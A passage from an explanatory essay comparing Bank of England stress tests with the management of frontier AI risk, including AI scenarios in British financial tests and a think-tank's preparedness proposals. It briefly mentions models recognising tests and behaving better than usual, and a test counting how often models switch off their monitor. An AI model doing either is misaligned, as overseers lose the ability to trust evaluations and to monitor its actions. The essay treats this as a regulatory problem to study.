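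The survey shows what five established industries do, but it can't show how much of their safety comes from risk modelling, because all five use it. Cybersecurity is probably the closest match for AI, because attackers adapt. Touzet and colleagues describe the lack of data in cybersecurity as a major difficulty.

### How a bank stress test works

Bank supervisors avoid part of this problem because they don't need to know how likely a scenario is. Each bank estimates what it would lose in the same crisis, and the supervisor compares the results. The Bank of England's *Stress testing* page describes similar tests for insurers and for clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets.

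The Bank's 2025 test covered the seven largest British banks and building societies. It combined deep recessions in Britain and the rest of the world with large falls in asset prices, higher global interest rates and heavy misconduct costs, according to FF News' *Bank of England launches the 2025 Bank Capital Stress Test*. The Bank said the scenario was not a forecast.

In an invented example, two banks each have £100 billion of risk-adjusted assets. The first has £15 billion of capital, which absorbs losses before depositors are affected, and the second has £14 billion. In a recession scenario, the first loses £5 billion, which leaves it with capital worth 10% of its risk-adjusted assets. The second loses £8 billion, which leaves it with 6%. If the minimum is 7%, the supervisor can tell the second bank to raise more capital or keep more of its profits. Both banks faced the same recession,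 so neither can blame its result on a harsher scenario.

The Financial Policy Committee (2025), the Bank of England body responsible for the stability of the financial system, concluded from the real test that British banks could keep supporting growth even if conditions became much worse than expected. In a May 2026 speech, *Operational resilience in a rapidly changing world*, Oakes credits yearly tests and the rebuilding of banks' capital with helping banks through the pandemic and the invasion of Ukraine. That is plausible, but Oakes sits on the committee. Governments also spent heavily to support borrowers during the pandemic, so it is hard to say how much the tests contributed.

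AI lacks most of what makes these tests possible:

| Bank stress tests | Frontier AI |
|---|---|
| Capital gives supervisors one measure for every bank | Nobody has a single measure of how close a model is to causing a disaster |
| Banks have records of losses from earlier recessions | Serious incidents are few, and developers replace models within months |
| A loan can't recognise a test | A model may recognise a test and behave better than usual |
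| More capital helps in almost any crisis | A safeguard against one kind of harm may do nothing about another |
| Supervisors can inspect a bank's accounts and order changes | Regulators' powers differ between countries, and some are new or untested |

A regulator could still use part of the method by giving every developer the same version of the password test from the European example and counting how often each model switches off its monitor. The results would be comparable across developers, which results from their own tests rarely are. But the regulator would learn little about other dangers from a good result. Because developers could train their models to pass, the regulator would have to keep changing the details of the test, and perhaps run it itself.

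### AI in Britain's financial tests

The Bank of England also runs tests that resemble Mengesha's registry more closely, because they examine how firms would keep services going rather than how much money they would lose. According to its *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*, the Bank will invite all systemically important firms in rotation, and taking part is voluntary. Organisations it doesn't regulate can join as observers and advisers. The 2026 test concerns the failure of a cloud provider, and the Bank will publish its general findings in summer 2027.

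Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, raised the idea of AI-specific stress tests in a speech in October 2024, according to The Insider's *Банк Англии смоделировал обвал рынков из-за скоординированного поведения ИИ-агентов*. But at the start of 2026, neither the Bank nor the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates firms' conduct, was running AI-specific tests of cyber or market risks, as Mortgage Solutions' *Regulators and govt are not doing enough to manage AI risks* (2026) reports. That January, Parliament's Treasury Committee told both to start and accused them of taking a "wait and see" approach, according to Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026).

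The Bank rejected that description in April. In a letter described in CNA's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*, Breeden said the Bank was already running simulations and working with other countries to find out whether AI trading agents might all sell at once in a crisis. The Insider adds that the researchers were also looking at a possible remedy, giving the agents goals that take account of public policy. This is scenario analysis, but the Bank was doing it with its partners and not requiring each firm to work through a common scenario.

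Firmer plans followed in November. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank will include a frontier AI scenario in its 2027 operational test and examine how firms respond and restore their services. The Bank also planned a December exercise in which the financial authorities would practise handling several AI incidents at once. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says that more capable agents and recent incidents have made cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to the financial system.

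The Bank's next system-wide exercise, which tests how banks, investors and markets affect one another, may also include AI. In October, Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), a Bloomberg report, cited unnamed sources who said officials were discussing this but had not decided. The current exercise already includes a fall in the value of AI companies, which is a financial shock rather than a failure of an AI system. By the end of November 2026, the Bank had planned an operational stress test with a frontier AI scenario but had no results from one.

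The 2027 test could provide most of what Mengesha's basic registry needs, including a scenario, a group of firms, a reviewing body and an exercise, but it may lack the AI developers. The Bank can invite them to observe or advise, but as observers they wouldn't have to commit to switching anything off. Britain has a legal regime for supervising outside suppliers that the financial system depends on. In April, a Treasury minister expected the first decisions about which companies it would cover to be made during 2026. If those companies included an AI developer, regulators would be in a stronger position to ask for its plans.

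The AI test may also report its findings too slowly. The 2026 test's findings will come out more than a year after its launch. With a similar delay, the AI test's findings would cover models that developers had already replaced. The Bank's Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum is a faster channel. The Bank launched it in July 2026 for regulators, the Treasury, the National Cyber Security Centre and financial firms with access to advanced models. Business Quarter describes it as a place to exchange information about cyber threats and defences. Its members could warn one another about a flaw in a scenario before the Bank publishes anything.

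### Preparing the government first

A government doesn't have to wait for companies to file plans before it writes its own. Egan, Michaels and Withers, in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, recommend that the United States get better at spotting AI risks, changing policy quickly and responding to incidents. Their proposals include:

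- making the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the government, the lead agency on AI risks, with enough money to do the job
- stronger legal protection for whistleblowers at AI companies
- a plan for compulsory information sharing and testing, in case the voluntary kind proves inadequate
- contingency plans for AI risk scenarios, so that officials can act faster when one occurs
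- a working group of national security agencies that reports regularly to Congress
- regular tabletop exercises with companies and non-profits, and a review after each incident

Egan and colleagues argue that voluntary sharing already faces difficulties and will probably become less reliable as companies have more to lose from openness. They present preparation as good for the industry, because a badly handled disaster could turn the public against AI, as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl turned it against nuclear power. This argument may make the proposals more acceptable to an administration that dislikes regulation.

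The plan for compulsory sharing is an "if-then" plan filed by the government, so it has the weakness Mengesha worries about in companies' plans. Without a definite trigger, such as two developers refusing a test in the same year, officials could always decide that the voluntary system was still working.

Government contingency plans are easier to start than a registry, but an agency that writes them alone may repeat the central bank's mistake in the payment case and count on something a company intends to switch off. Joint exercises could reveal some of these clashes between plans. A registry would be more systematic, because its staff would compare the written plans even for scenarios nobody had rehearsed.

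Governments have so far adopted parts of these ideas, but not a whole system. Mengesha calls his registry a tentative proposal and names no government that has agreed to run one. The EU has come closest to audited modelling, but it has not set a common limit. The US Army's April 2026 exercise with technology executives resembles the joint exercises that CNAS recommended, but the Army has not linked its exercise to the CNAS report.
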